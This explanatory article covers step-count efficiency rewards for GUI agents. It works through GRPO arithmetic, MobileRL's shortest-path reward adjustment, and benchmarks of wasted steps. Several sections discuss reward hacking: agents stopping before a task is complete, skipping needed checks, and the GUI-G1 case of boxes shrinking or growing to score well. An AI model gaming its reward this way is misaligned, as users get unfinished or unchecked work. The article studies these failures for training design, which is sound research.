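# Rewarding GUI agents for short action sequences: how efficiency rewards work and how they are gamed

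## How GUI agents are trained and what reward hacking means

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields that a person uses on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop. It reads the screen and issues actions such as tap, swipe, type and finish. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many training recipes include an efficiency reward, which is any part of the reward that rises when the agent uses fewer steps. It is meant to make agents finish quickly, but a model may learn to collect it in ways that don't help the user, such as stopping before the task is complete.

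### The loop, the actions and the score

A GUI agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, often with a text list of the elements on the screen, and picks an action. The device carries out the action, and a new screenshot shows the result. One pass through the loop is a step. The sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and its length $T$ is its number of steps.

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI for training Android agents, gives its agent nine actions. Six are Tap, Swipe, Long Press, Type, Home and Launch, which opens a named app. Back returns to the previous screen, so the agent can leave a screen it opened by mistake. Wait pauses for three seconds, which is useful only while a page is loading. Finish ends the attempt, and the agent must also learn to recognise when the task is complete so that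 it issues Finish at the right moment.

An agent may never issue Finish, so designers also set a step limit. MobileRL's limit is 50 steps. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, typically allows twice as many steps as human annotators needed. One agent in the paper's tests often reached the limit because it kept repeating useless actions, such as endless scrolling.

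The outcome reward, given at the end of an attempt, is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. AndroidWorld mostly determines this by inspecting the device. For a calendar task, a rule checks whether the requested event now exists. Where no such rule is available, developers can use a second model, called a judge, to decide from the screenshots whether the agent succeeded. MobileRL does this for part of its training data. Instead of rewarding the agent only at the end, developers can give it process rewards for individual steps during the attempt, such as opening the right app.

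In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a single 0-or-1 reward at the end of a trajectory as typical. They note a drawback, which is that trajectories run 50 to 200 steps and the reward doesn't show which of those steps helped.

### A calendar event in 5 steps or 10

Take the instruction "add an event called Dentist tomorrow at 3 pm", which resembles the calendar tasks in AndroidWorld. Suppose that the app opens on a weekly view, and that tapping an empty slot brings up a form with the date and time already in place. Here are two hypothetical routes to the same result:

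| Step | Shortest route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch the calendar | Launch the calendar |
| 2 | Tap tomorrow's 3 pm slot | Swipe to next week |
| 3 | Type "Dentist" | Swipe back |
| 4 | Tap Save | Tap tomorrow's 3 pm slot |
| 5 | Finish | Type "Dentist" |
| 6 | | Tap the reminder settings |
| 7 | | Back |
| 8 | | Tap Save |
| 9 | | Tap the saved event to check it |
| 10 | | Finish |

Both routes leave the right event in the calendar, so both earn an outcome reward of 1. Four of the detour's five extra steps achieve nothing. The other, step nine, opens the saved event, which could reveal a wrong date while there is still time to correct it. Simply counting steps gives this check the same weight as the stray swipe.

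### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the training method behind MobileRL and many other GUI agents. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning, as a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The older algorithm learns a baseline, an estimate of how well an attempt should go, and compares the actual result with it. GRPO does away with the learned estimate and compares attempts with one another. The model tries the same task several times from the same starting point (16 times in MobileRL), and the score of each attempt counts only relative to the rest of its group:

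$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule keeps each update small. With MobileRL's setting, training on a good attempt stops raising the probability of a piece of output once it has risen by 20 per cent, and training on a bad attempt stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20 per cent.

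For example, if the model tries the calendar task eight times and succeeds four times, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. This calculation divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its statement of GRPO. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the convention; dividing by seven instead of eight would give advantages of about ±0.94.

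Every step of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the 10-step detour is among the four successes, its stray swipe gets +1, the same as tapping Save. If one of the failures did everything right except save the event, its correct steps all get −1. Much of this should average out over many attempts, since stray swipes also occur in failed attempts. But the outcome reward doesn't directly penalize a harmless detour.

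The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all attempts at a task get the same score, because the standard deviation is then small. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. This is welcome if the success is real, but a false success, an attempt scored as complete although the task was not done, also gets more than twice the weight it would have had in an evenly split group.

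If all eight attempts succeed, the mean is 1, every reward equals the mean, and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage would then be zero divided by zero, but in practice implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, and the same holds when all eight attempts fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent group" for both cases. Silent groups become common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training. The system therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results.

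An efficiency reward can also create a training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds, because it gives the successes different rewards. MobileRL does this with its shortest-path reward adjustment (SPA), which scales a successful attempt's reward by its length relative to the shortest success. Because the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny length bonus can have a large effect when every attempt succeeds. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, and the four short ones receive a reward of 1.00 while the four long ones receive 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, just as if the four long attempts had failed. (The small constant in the denominator hardly matters as long as it is far below 0.005.) In a group that also contains failures, the difference of 0.01 is minor compared with the gap between 1 and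 0.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want but cannot observe directly, from the proxy, which is the reward that the training code computes. Hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards behaviour that scores well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimization.

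"Specification gaming" is a near-synonym for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) treats it as the broader term, for satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward or measuring mechanism. A step bonus that goes wrong fits either description. Neither requires the model to intend anything, because an attempt that happens to score well gets a positive advantage, and training then makes its actions more common.

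In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) documented a GUI case unrelated to the number of steps. They studied grounding, the subtask of locating the screen element that a description refers to. The model predicts a box around the element, and they compared two common rewards for that box. The hit reward is 1 if the centre of the predicted box lies inside the true box. The overlap reward, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

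Training with the hit reward raised accuracy, but overlap fell later in training and the boxes shrank until they were typically smaller than the element. Training with the overlap reward raised overlap but lowered accuracy, and the boxes grew well beyond the element. Neither formula specifies small or large boxes. The paper's explanation is that the highest-scoring attempts in each group tended to have small boxes under the hit reward and large ones under the overlap reward, and GRPO reinforced whatever those attempts had in common.

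If the agent only needs somewhere to tap, the centre of a box that is too small still works, so the hit reward was adequate for that purpose. The overlap reward failed more clearly, since the reward went up while the model located fewer elements correctly. Zhou and colleagues added a third reward for matching the edges of the true box, and both measures improved. When they used the third reward alone, the model did not even produce answers in the correct format. They suspect that this reward gave some credit even for poor predictions. Designers of step bonuses similarly have to decide whether a failed attempt can earn any of the bonus. Giving the bonus only when the task was judged complete is called success gating.

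### Why designers want fewer steps, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to reward short action sequences is waiting time. In 2024, Rawles and colleagues found that agents built on large models took about three times as long as people to complete tasks; their own agent averaged 3.9 minutes per task. Every step also requires another call to the model with a fresh screenshot, which costs money when the agent is in use and slows training. Xu and colleagues needed more than 40 hours for 100 training updates, and Hu and colleagues describe the delay of using real interfaces as a bottleneck that is leading researchers towards learned simulations.

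Longer routes also offer more chances of error. If each step goes right 98 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the task fail, the 5-step calendar route succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and the 10-step detour about 82 per cent. That assumption is harsh, because an agent on a phone can often undo a mistake with Back. Some extra steps also exist to catch mistakes, so the calculation supports removing the stray swipes but gives little guidance on whether to remove the check in step 9.

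Rewarding short trajectories can therefore fail in two opposite ways. An agent may take too few actions by issuing Finish before saving the event, guessing a detail it should have looked up, or skipping a check the task needed. It may also take too many actions, because a reward meant to improve its behavior ends up encouraging redundant ones.

Agents also skip steps and make needless checks without any efficiency reward. Xu and colleagues compare three of their agents on a calendar task, creating a weekly event at 14:00 that lasts an hour. One agent made redundant checks and still set a time of 16:00 where 15:00 was correct. Another skipped an adjustment and saved the wrong duration. Both came from stages of training that use supervised examples, before reinforcement learning began. The third agent, after reinforcement learning with SPA, completed the task without redundant actions. Xu and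 colleagues chose this single task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often these faults occur. It does mean that a skipped step or a needless check in a trained agent is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Showing reward hacking requires a comparison with the same agent trained without the efficiency reward.

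## How many unnecessary actions agents take, and what a step count misses

A designer who adds an efficiency reward assumes that agents take unnecessary steps, and several benchmarks measure how many. These benchmarks test already trained agents, so they show how much waste an efficiency reward could remove, but not what an agent would learn from one. The results also depend on what each benchmark counts as a step.

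### Comparing agents with human reference trajectories

Researchers usually measure unnecessary actions by comparing an agent's trajectory with a short one that a person worked out for the same task. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) did this for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Two computer science students wrote down the fewest actions they thought each task needed, checked each other's routes, and ran them to confirm that they worked. The average route length ranges from 2.8 actions for tasks in the image editor GIMP to 13.2 for spreadsheet tasks.

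Abhyankar and colleagues then scored 16 agents against these references and concluded that the leading ones take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This is not a direct count of steps. It comes from their weighted efficiency score (WES):

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $h_i$ is the number of steps in the human reference, and $a_i$ is the number the agent took. The second bracket lowers the score for steps spent on failures, where $\bar a_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of a failed attempt and $S$ is the step limit. The best agent completed 41.4 per cent of the tasks and had a WES of 15.6 per cent. Dividing the first number by the second gives the figure of 2.7. The figure of 4.3 uses a stricter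 reference, which counts actions that a person could carry out from the same screenshot as one step.

The ratio therefore combines extra steps on completed tasks with steps spent on failed ones. For example, an agent might complete 40 per cent of its tasks in exactly the human number of steps and spend an average of 30 of the 50 permitted steps on the rest. Its WES would be 0.40 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, so the same division (0.40 / 0.16) would give 2.5, even though it took no extra steps on the tasks it completed.

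*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower range, 1.4 to 2.7 times, from a separate efficiency study, probably an earlier version of OSWorld-Human. On UI-CUBE's own benchmark of 226 business-software tasks, people who had never used the applications completed 97.9 per cent of the simple tasks but only 61.2 per cent of the complex ones. The students behind OSWorld-Human, by contrast, often had a written solution to follow, so their routes are closer to the minimum for someone who already knows how to do the task than to what an ordinary user would do.

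*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,910 much shorter tasks, each built around one interface component such as a date picker or a slider. The median human reference is two steps. Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2 per cent of the tasks, but only 56.1 per cent within the human number of steps and 85.3 per cent within twice that number. In this mode one step can contain up to four actions, so the figures, if anything, overstate the agent's efficiency. When the same model worked from a screenshot and a text list of the screen's elements, with one action per step, it completed fewer tasks (89.6 per cent) but far more of them within the human count (74.7 per cent). The gap between completing a task and completing it within the human count therefore depends on the agent's interface as well as the model. Because the references are so short, a single extra action on a typical task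 is enough to miss the human count.

### What EQA measures

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, proposed a score that needs no human reference, the Efficiency–Quality Area (EQA). Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks in a row, with a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps on each. After $k$ tasks it has used $T_k$ steps in total, including those on failed tasks, and has completed $S_k$ tasks. The share of the whole budget used so far is $u_k = T_k/(N\,t_{\max})$. The score is then

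$$R(u)=\max_{k:\,u_k\le u}\frac{S_k}{N},\qquad \text{EQA}=\int_0^1 R(u)\,du$$

$R(u)$ is the share of all tasks the agent has completed after using a fraction $u$ of the budget. EQA is the area under that curve, so it rises when the agent completes more tasks or takes fewer steps.

Agents can rank differently on EQA than on completion rate. On single-application tasks with a 50-step limit, GPT-4o paired with a small model for locating screen elements completed 26.6 per cent, and UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained for GUI work, completed 25.3 per cent. UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored higher on EQA, with 19.6 per cent against 18.7 per cent.

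EQA depends on the order of the tasks because they share one step budget. Suppose an agent has two tasks with a limit of 10 steps each, for a shared budget of 20. It completes one task in 4 steps and fails the other after 10. For this same work, EQA is 0.5 × (1 − 4/20) = 0.40 if the success comes first and 0.5 × (1 − 14/20) = 0.15 if the failure comes first.

Wang and colleagues also divide EQA by the success rate and incorrectly interpret the result as the average share of steps left over when a task succeeds, with 0 as the worst value. An agent that completed each of 100 tasks on the last permitted step would still get a ratio of about 0.5, because its early successes come while most of the shared step budget is unused. The lowest ratio they report, 0.503 for Claude 3.7 with a 15-step limit, is therefore close to the expected ratio for an agent that uses up its limit on every task, and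 doesn't mean that the agent typically finished halfway through its limit.

### Steps, time and cost

All of these measures count waste in steps, but users care about waiting time and cost. ComponentBench has two modes in which agents pick elements from a text list or by numbered marks on the screenshot. In these modes, the median agent used as many steps as the human reference. But even the fastest configuration in the benchmark, which used the numbered marks, took 3.7 times as long as a person.

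Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured time and cost directly in *cua-speedrun*, running 56 agent configurations on a 50-task subset of OSWorld with identical virtual machines. Timing starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches its limit. They count actions separately from batches. A batch, which corresponds to a step as the term is used here, is one request that may contain several actions, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Some of their averages per task, including failures, are below. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

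| Model and effort | Score | Steps | Actions | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 5.9 | 19.1 | 90 s | $0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | 7.1 | 19.9 | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 20.0 | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 14.0 | 23.8 | 86 s | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 11.7 | 53.6 | 444 s | $0.50 |

Among these agents, step count is a poor guide to cost or speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the xhigh version of Astra have the same score, the same time and almost the same number of actions, but Gemini takes more than twice as many steps and costs less than a sixth as much. Claude Opus 5 takes more than twice as many steps as Astra at low effort, but finishes slightly sooner. Kimi K3 takes fewer steps than Gemini or Claude but is by far the slowest, partly because it generates much more text.

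Within a single agent, however, taking more actions per step does save time. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted Astra at xhigh effort to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6 per cent but its mean time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

More thinking can also reduce the number of steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, made 56.0 calls per task at low effort and 32.5 at medium effort. Although it generated more text at medium effort, its time fell from 492 to 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6 to 57.6 per cent. At low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, took nearly twice as long at medium effort as at low effort and got the same score.

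Steps in the same trajectory also take different amounts of time. Many agents send the model the whole history at every step, so the input keeps growing. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps can take about three times as long as early ones. Removing a late step from a long trajectory may therefore save more time than removing an early one.

A script can replace a long series of clicks, for instance by changing every row of a spreadsheet with one command. OSWorld-Human mostly excludes scripts from its references because typical users don't write them, so an agent that uses one can finish in fewer steps than the "minimum". ToolCUA, a training method for desktop agents, includes a reward for tool use. But a step count doesn't measure how long an action takes or how risky it is. A script that runs for a minute counts as one step, as does a tap that opens a menu or sends a message. An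 agent can leave a menu with Back, but it usually can't recall a message. Designers can reward low latency instead of few rounds of interaction, but latency doesn't capture risk either. An experiment described later compares the two rewards.

### Redundant actions and useful extra ones

The most visible kind of redundant action is the repeated click. Abhyankar and colleagues describe GTA1, an agent in which one model plans each action and another finds the screen coordinates for it. Asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 used all 100 permitted steps and failed, with 72 of them wasted in loops. In the longest loop, the planner correctly instructed the other model to open the search engine list, but that model kept choosing a point near the browser's tabs. That loop alone took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. This failure calls for a better model for locating elements, since a penalty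 on steps would at most teach the agent to give up sooner.

Guan and colleagues, working from a larger sample, similarly treat looping as a symptom of being stuck. Of the failed attempts they analysed, 55.8 per cent ended in repeated actions, and these loops accompanied every type of underlying error at broadly similar rates.

Detours are a second source of waste. After a wrong step, GTA1 typically took several more steps to detect the mistake, then tried new actions to get back on track instead of returning directly to the last correct screen. Some recovery steps are unavoidable, because pressing Back is the right action once the agent has opened the wrong page, even though it is redundant compared with an error-free route.

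Waiting is similar, since its value depends on whether the screen is still changing. Standard test software pauses for two seconds after each action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version without the pause, which cut the time for processing actions and screenshots from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, and the number of steps rose from 5.9 to 8.2. In one case, Astra opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot taken before the dialog had appeared, and 5.8 seconds later requested a new one. Some wait was necessary, but Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a tenth of a second would have been enough.

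Finally, an agent may keep acting after it has reached the goal. Wang and colleagues list this among the main inefficiencies in MMBench-GUI. They recommend training agents to issue Finish once every sub-goal is met and penalizing unnecessary actions during reinforcement learning. Their evidence is indirect, because EQA doesn't record when the agent reached the goal. ComponentBench can't show how often this happens on real pages, because it displays a success banner as soon as the task is complete, which makes stopping easier.

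Some actions that look unnecessary are required. In one ComponentBench task, the agent must select filters for a table of invoices and then click Apply. If it skips that click, the filters do not take effect and the attempt fails. A missing confirmation of this kind was the main cause of 11.6 per cent of failures in an automatic classification covering five models. When a language model classified the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was 20.0 per cent.

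It is harder to tell whether a check is unnecessary. Opening the saved event to check its date helps only in attempts where the date is wrong. Judging whether a check is useful therefore requires knowing how often attempts without it go wrong, which can't be learned by comparing a successful trajectory with a shorter successful one.

The calendar task shows how badly a step count can track these distinctions once a step may contain several actions. The detour had ten actions: four useless ones, one check of the saved event, and the five that the task needs. As a worked example, an agent could pack the same ten actions into five steps:

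1. Launch the calendar.
2. Swipe to next week, swipe back, and tap tomorrow's 3 pm slot.
3. Type "Dentist", open the reminder settings, go back, and tap Save.
4. Tap the saved event to check it.
5. Finish.

The step count has halved and now matches the shortest route at one action per step, although the agent still does everything it did before. If the agent also drops the check and puts Finish in the same step as Save, the count falls to three, but the agent still takes all four useless actions and has lost its chance to notice a wrong date.

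## The shortest-path reward adjustment in MobileRL

MobileRL's shortest-path reward adjustment (SPA) gives longer successful trajectories a smaller reward than the shortest one. Xu and colleagues argue that if every success earns the same reward, as with a plain outcome reward, training drifts towards long trajectories, because each step adds a term to the update and a long success has more steps.

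### Do long successes get more weight?

The answer depends on how the training code averages over steps. Leaving out clipping and a small penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, MobileRL's published objective amounts to

$$J=\frac{A_1\bar\rho_1+\dots+A_G\bar\rho_G}{G},\qquad \bar\rho_i=\frac{\rho_{i,1}+\dots+\rho_{i,T_i}}{T_i}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, and $T_i$ is its number of steps. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the model's new probability of the action at step $t$ divided by its old probability, and $\bar\rho_i$ is the average of these ratios over the attempt. Training adjusts the model to raise $J$.

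Dividing by $T_i$ cancels the effect that Xu and colleagues describe. A 10-step success contributes twice as many terms as a 5-step success, but each term counts half as much. The alternative is to average over everything in the group at once, as the DAPO system does. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out both formulas for text, where the unit is the token, a short fragment of text, instead of the step. As a worked example, take a group with just the two calendar routes and give both the same advantage:

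| Averaging | Each step of the 5-step route | Each step of the 10-step route | Whole 5-step route | Whole 10-step route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each attempt, then over attempts (MobileRL's formula) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over all 15 steps | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

So the long route does get more weight if the code averages over all steps. But this still doesn't mean that training favours the detour. Suppose the two routes differ in one decision: at step 2, the agent either taps the 3 pm slot or swipes to another week. If it does each half the time and always succeeds, averaging over all steps gives the tap and the swipe equal weight, and neither becomes more likely at the other's expense. The long route's extra weight falls on later steps, after the agent has already left the short route. (The balance also holds on average when the agent prefers one route, because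 each example of a rarer action shifts the probabilities further.)

With MobileRL's formula, the tap gets a weight of 0.10 and the swipe 0.05, so training favours the short route even without an efficiency reward. This is the opposite of the bias SPA is meant to correct.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias in GRPO for models that solve mathematics problems. Dividing by length strengthens the update for each token of a short correct answer, so training favours short correct answers. Among wrong answers, it favours long ones, because their penalty is spread over more tokens. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and the division of the advantage by the standard deviation. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer and longer during training.

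*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same two effects. In its experiments with a supervised alternative to GRPO, training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone, which suggests that the incorrect answers cause much of the growth. The size of the effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance, but more serious in a related method, GSPO. All of this evidence concerns the length of written answers, so it shows how the formula behaves but not how many taps a GUI agent will make.

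The same arithmetic somewhat discourages a GUI agent from stopping early. Suppose one attempt fails because the agent issues Finish at step 3, and another fails because it scrolls until the 50-step limit. If both attempts have the same negative advantage, MobileRL's formula penalizes the premature Finish about 17 times as strongly as any single scroll. The drawback is that each useless scroll in a long failure gets only a very small penalty.

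### Which averaging did MobileRL use?

A published formula may differ from what the code computes. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm behind GRPO, and found that all divided by response length, although the algorithm's formula does not. For MobileRL, the table of main hyperparameters gives the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of attempts per task, but not the averaging method. The roadmap in Xu and colleagues' public repository lists an evaluation framework and a trained model, but not the training code. The code may therefore have given long trajectories more weight than the formula implies.

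This could happen without anyone intending it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a framework for training agents inside the software that runs them, explain that one attempt can become several training samples. The surrounding software may summarize the history partway through, for instance, or start a second agent. In their coding experiments, an attempt produced 2.4 samples on average. They illustrate the consequences with a batch of three attempts, A, B and C. If every token contributes equally, the attempts' shares of the update work out as follows:

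| Averaging | A: 2 samples, 150 tokens | B: 3 samples, 90 tokens | C: 1 sample, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Within each sample, then over samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Within each attempt, then over attempts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging over samples gives B the most weight because B is split into more samples, even though A is longer. A GUI agent receives a new screenshot at every step, so a developer might well store each step as a separate sample. The 10-step route would then count twice as much as the 5-step route, and Xu and colleagues would be right about the extra gradient terms. But the tap and the swipe at step 2 would still get equal weight.

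He and colleagues also compared ways of averaging while training a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. With advantages computed per attempt, the best validation score was 33.1 per cent when they averaged over all tokens and 38.2 per cent when they averaged within each attempt first. Their baseline, which computed advantages per sample and averaged over all tokens, reached 35.0 per cent. The choice of averaging can therefore affect success, but the comparison didn't measure length, so it doesn't show that either method makes agents take longer routes. They also found that averaging over all tokens could make training unstable late on, when a batch contained many long failures. SPA would not directly fix this, since it adjusts only the rewards of successes.

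A simpler argument for SPA is that users of phone agents prefer short routes, as Xu and colleagues also point out. A designer who wants short routes has reason to reward them whether or not the existing loss is biased.

### How SPA sets the reward

For an attempt of $T$ steps, SPA sets the reward to

$$R=r\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the outcome reward, $T_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest successful attempt at the same task, and $\alpha \in (0, 1]$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The fraction is the share of the attempt's steps beyond $T_{\min}$. A failure gets 0 no matter how short it is, so SPA is success-gated.

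If the shortest success at the calendar task takes 5 steps, it earns the full reward of 1. Half the steps of the 10-step detour are surplus, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The table extends this worked example to other lengths:

| Steps in a successful attempt | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
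| 50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

As a successful attempt gets longer, its reward falls toward $1-\alpha$ but never below it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every success earns more than half the full reward. Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.0$, the strongest setting they allow, which simplifies the formula to $T_{\min}/T$ and lowers the floor to zero. Only the 50-step limit then keeps the reward for a slow success from approaching zero.

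The first extra steps lower the reward the most, especially on short tasks. With $\alpha = 1$, one extra step lowers the reward by 17 per cent if the shortest success took 5 steps, but by only 5 per cent if it took 20. Opening the saved event to check its date would therefore lower the reward much more in the calendar task than a similar check would at the end of a long form, although a wrong date may be equally serious in both.

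A slow success can even get a negative advantage. Suppose that, of eight attempts, four succeed in 5 steps, two succeed in 25 steps, and two fail. Under a plain outcome reward, all six successes get an advantage of +0.58. Under SPA with $\alpha = 1$, the 25-step successes get a reward of 0.2, below the group's mean of 0.55. Their advantage is therefore −0.77, not far from the failures' −1.21. Training then makes the actions in those attempts less likely, although they did what the user asked. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the slow successes get an advantage of only −0.12 and the failures −1.59. In a group like this one, $\alpha$ controls how far the agent should trade success for speed.

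The reward also depends on what happened in the other attempts. With $\alpha = 1$, the same 10-step trajectory earns 1 if no other success was shorter and 0.5 if one took 5 steps. (A false success can set $T_{\min}$ too, which lowers the reward of genuine successes.)

### Why α can cancel out

When every attempt in a group succeeds, the value of $\alpha$ makes no difference. Write $x_i=(T_i-T_{\min})/T_i$ for the surplus share of attempt $i$, with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ over the group. Each reward is then $1-\alpha x_i$. The mean reward is $1-\alpha\bar x$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\alpha\sigma_x$. Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives

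$$A_i=\frac{(1-\alpha x_i)-(1-\alpha\bar x)}{\alpha\sigma_x}=-\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sigma_x}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the differences between the rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up, as in the earlier example where a bonus of 0.01 produced advantages of +1 and −1. The only exceptions are groups in which all the lengths are equal, so the standard deviation is zero, and values of $\alpha$ so small that the constant in the denominator outweighs the standard deviation.

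When some attempts fail, $\alpha$ does matter. The next table compares two groups of eight attempts. The mixed group has two 5-step successes, two 10-step successes and four failures. The other group has four 5-step successes and four 10-step successes.

| α | Mixed group: 5 steps | Mixed group: 10 steps | Mixed group: failure | All succeed: 5 steps | All succeed: 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
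| 0.01 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

A designer who cautiously sets $\alpha = 0.01$ therefore gets a weak preference for short routes on tasks that the agent sometimes fails, but a full-strength preference on tasks where every attempt succeeds. If the agent succeeds at a task 95 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, all 16 attempts in a MobileRL group will succeed about 44 per cent of the time.

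The effect is largest when a single attempt differs from the rest. Suppose 15 attempts at the calendar task succeed in 5 steps, and a sixteenth also succeeds but takes a sixth step to check the saved event. The sixteenth attempt gets an advantage of −3.87 for any ordinary value of $\alpha$. A single failure among 15 successes would get the same advantage under a plain outcome reward. Clipping limits how far a single update can move the model, but it doesn't make the penalty for a check smaller than the penalty for a failure.

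Liu and colleagues criticize dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to groups with nearly equal rewards. Their Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, as the formula in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows. In the all-success group from the table, the advantages would then be ±0.25 with $\alpha = 1$ and ±0.0025 with $\alpha = 0.01$, so $\alpha$ would again control the strength of the efficiency reward. But a rare success on a hard task would no longer get the large advantage that the division gives it, and Xu and colleagues regard such successes as especially informative.

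### Redundant actions in every successful attempt

SPA can detect waste only by comparing an attempt with a shorter successful one in the same group. If every successful attempt contains the same redundant actions, $T_{\min}$ includes them and SPA does not penalize them.

Suppose the agent always opens the reminder settings and goes back before it saves the event. Its shortest success now takes 7 steps instead of 5, and it still earns a reward of 1. If all the attempts follow this route, they earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If some attempts fail for other reasons, the result is worse, because the two useless steps are part of successful attempts and get a positive advantage along with the useful steps.

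When every attempt in the group wastes the same steps, the penalty for other wasted steps also shrinks. With $\alpha = 1$, an attempt that takes five steps more than the shortest success earns 5/10 = 0.50 if the shortest success takes 5 steps, but 7/12 ≈ 0.58 if two shared wasted steps raise the shortest to 7.

Supervised training can create such habits. MobileRL's agents first learn from expert demonstrations and may copy unnecessary steps that the demonstrators regularly took. Reinforcement learning removes an unnecessary step only after some attempt succeeds without it. If the agent leaves the step out 2 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28 per cent chance of including at least one without it.

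Once that happens, SPA has a large effect. If all 16 attempts succeed and one takes 5 steps instead of 7, that one gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. This helps when the shorter attempt skipped a pointless visit to the reminder settings. But SPA would treat an attempt that skipped checking the date the same way, as long as the date happened to be right.

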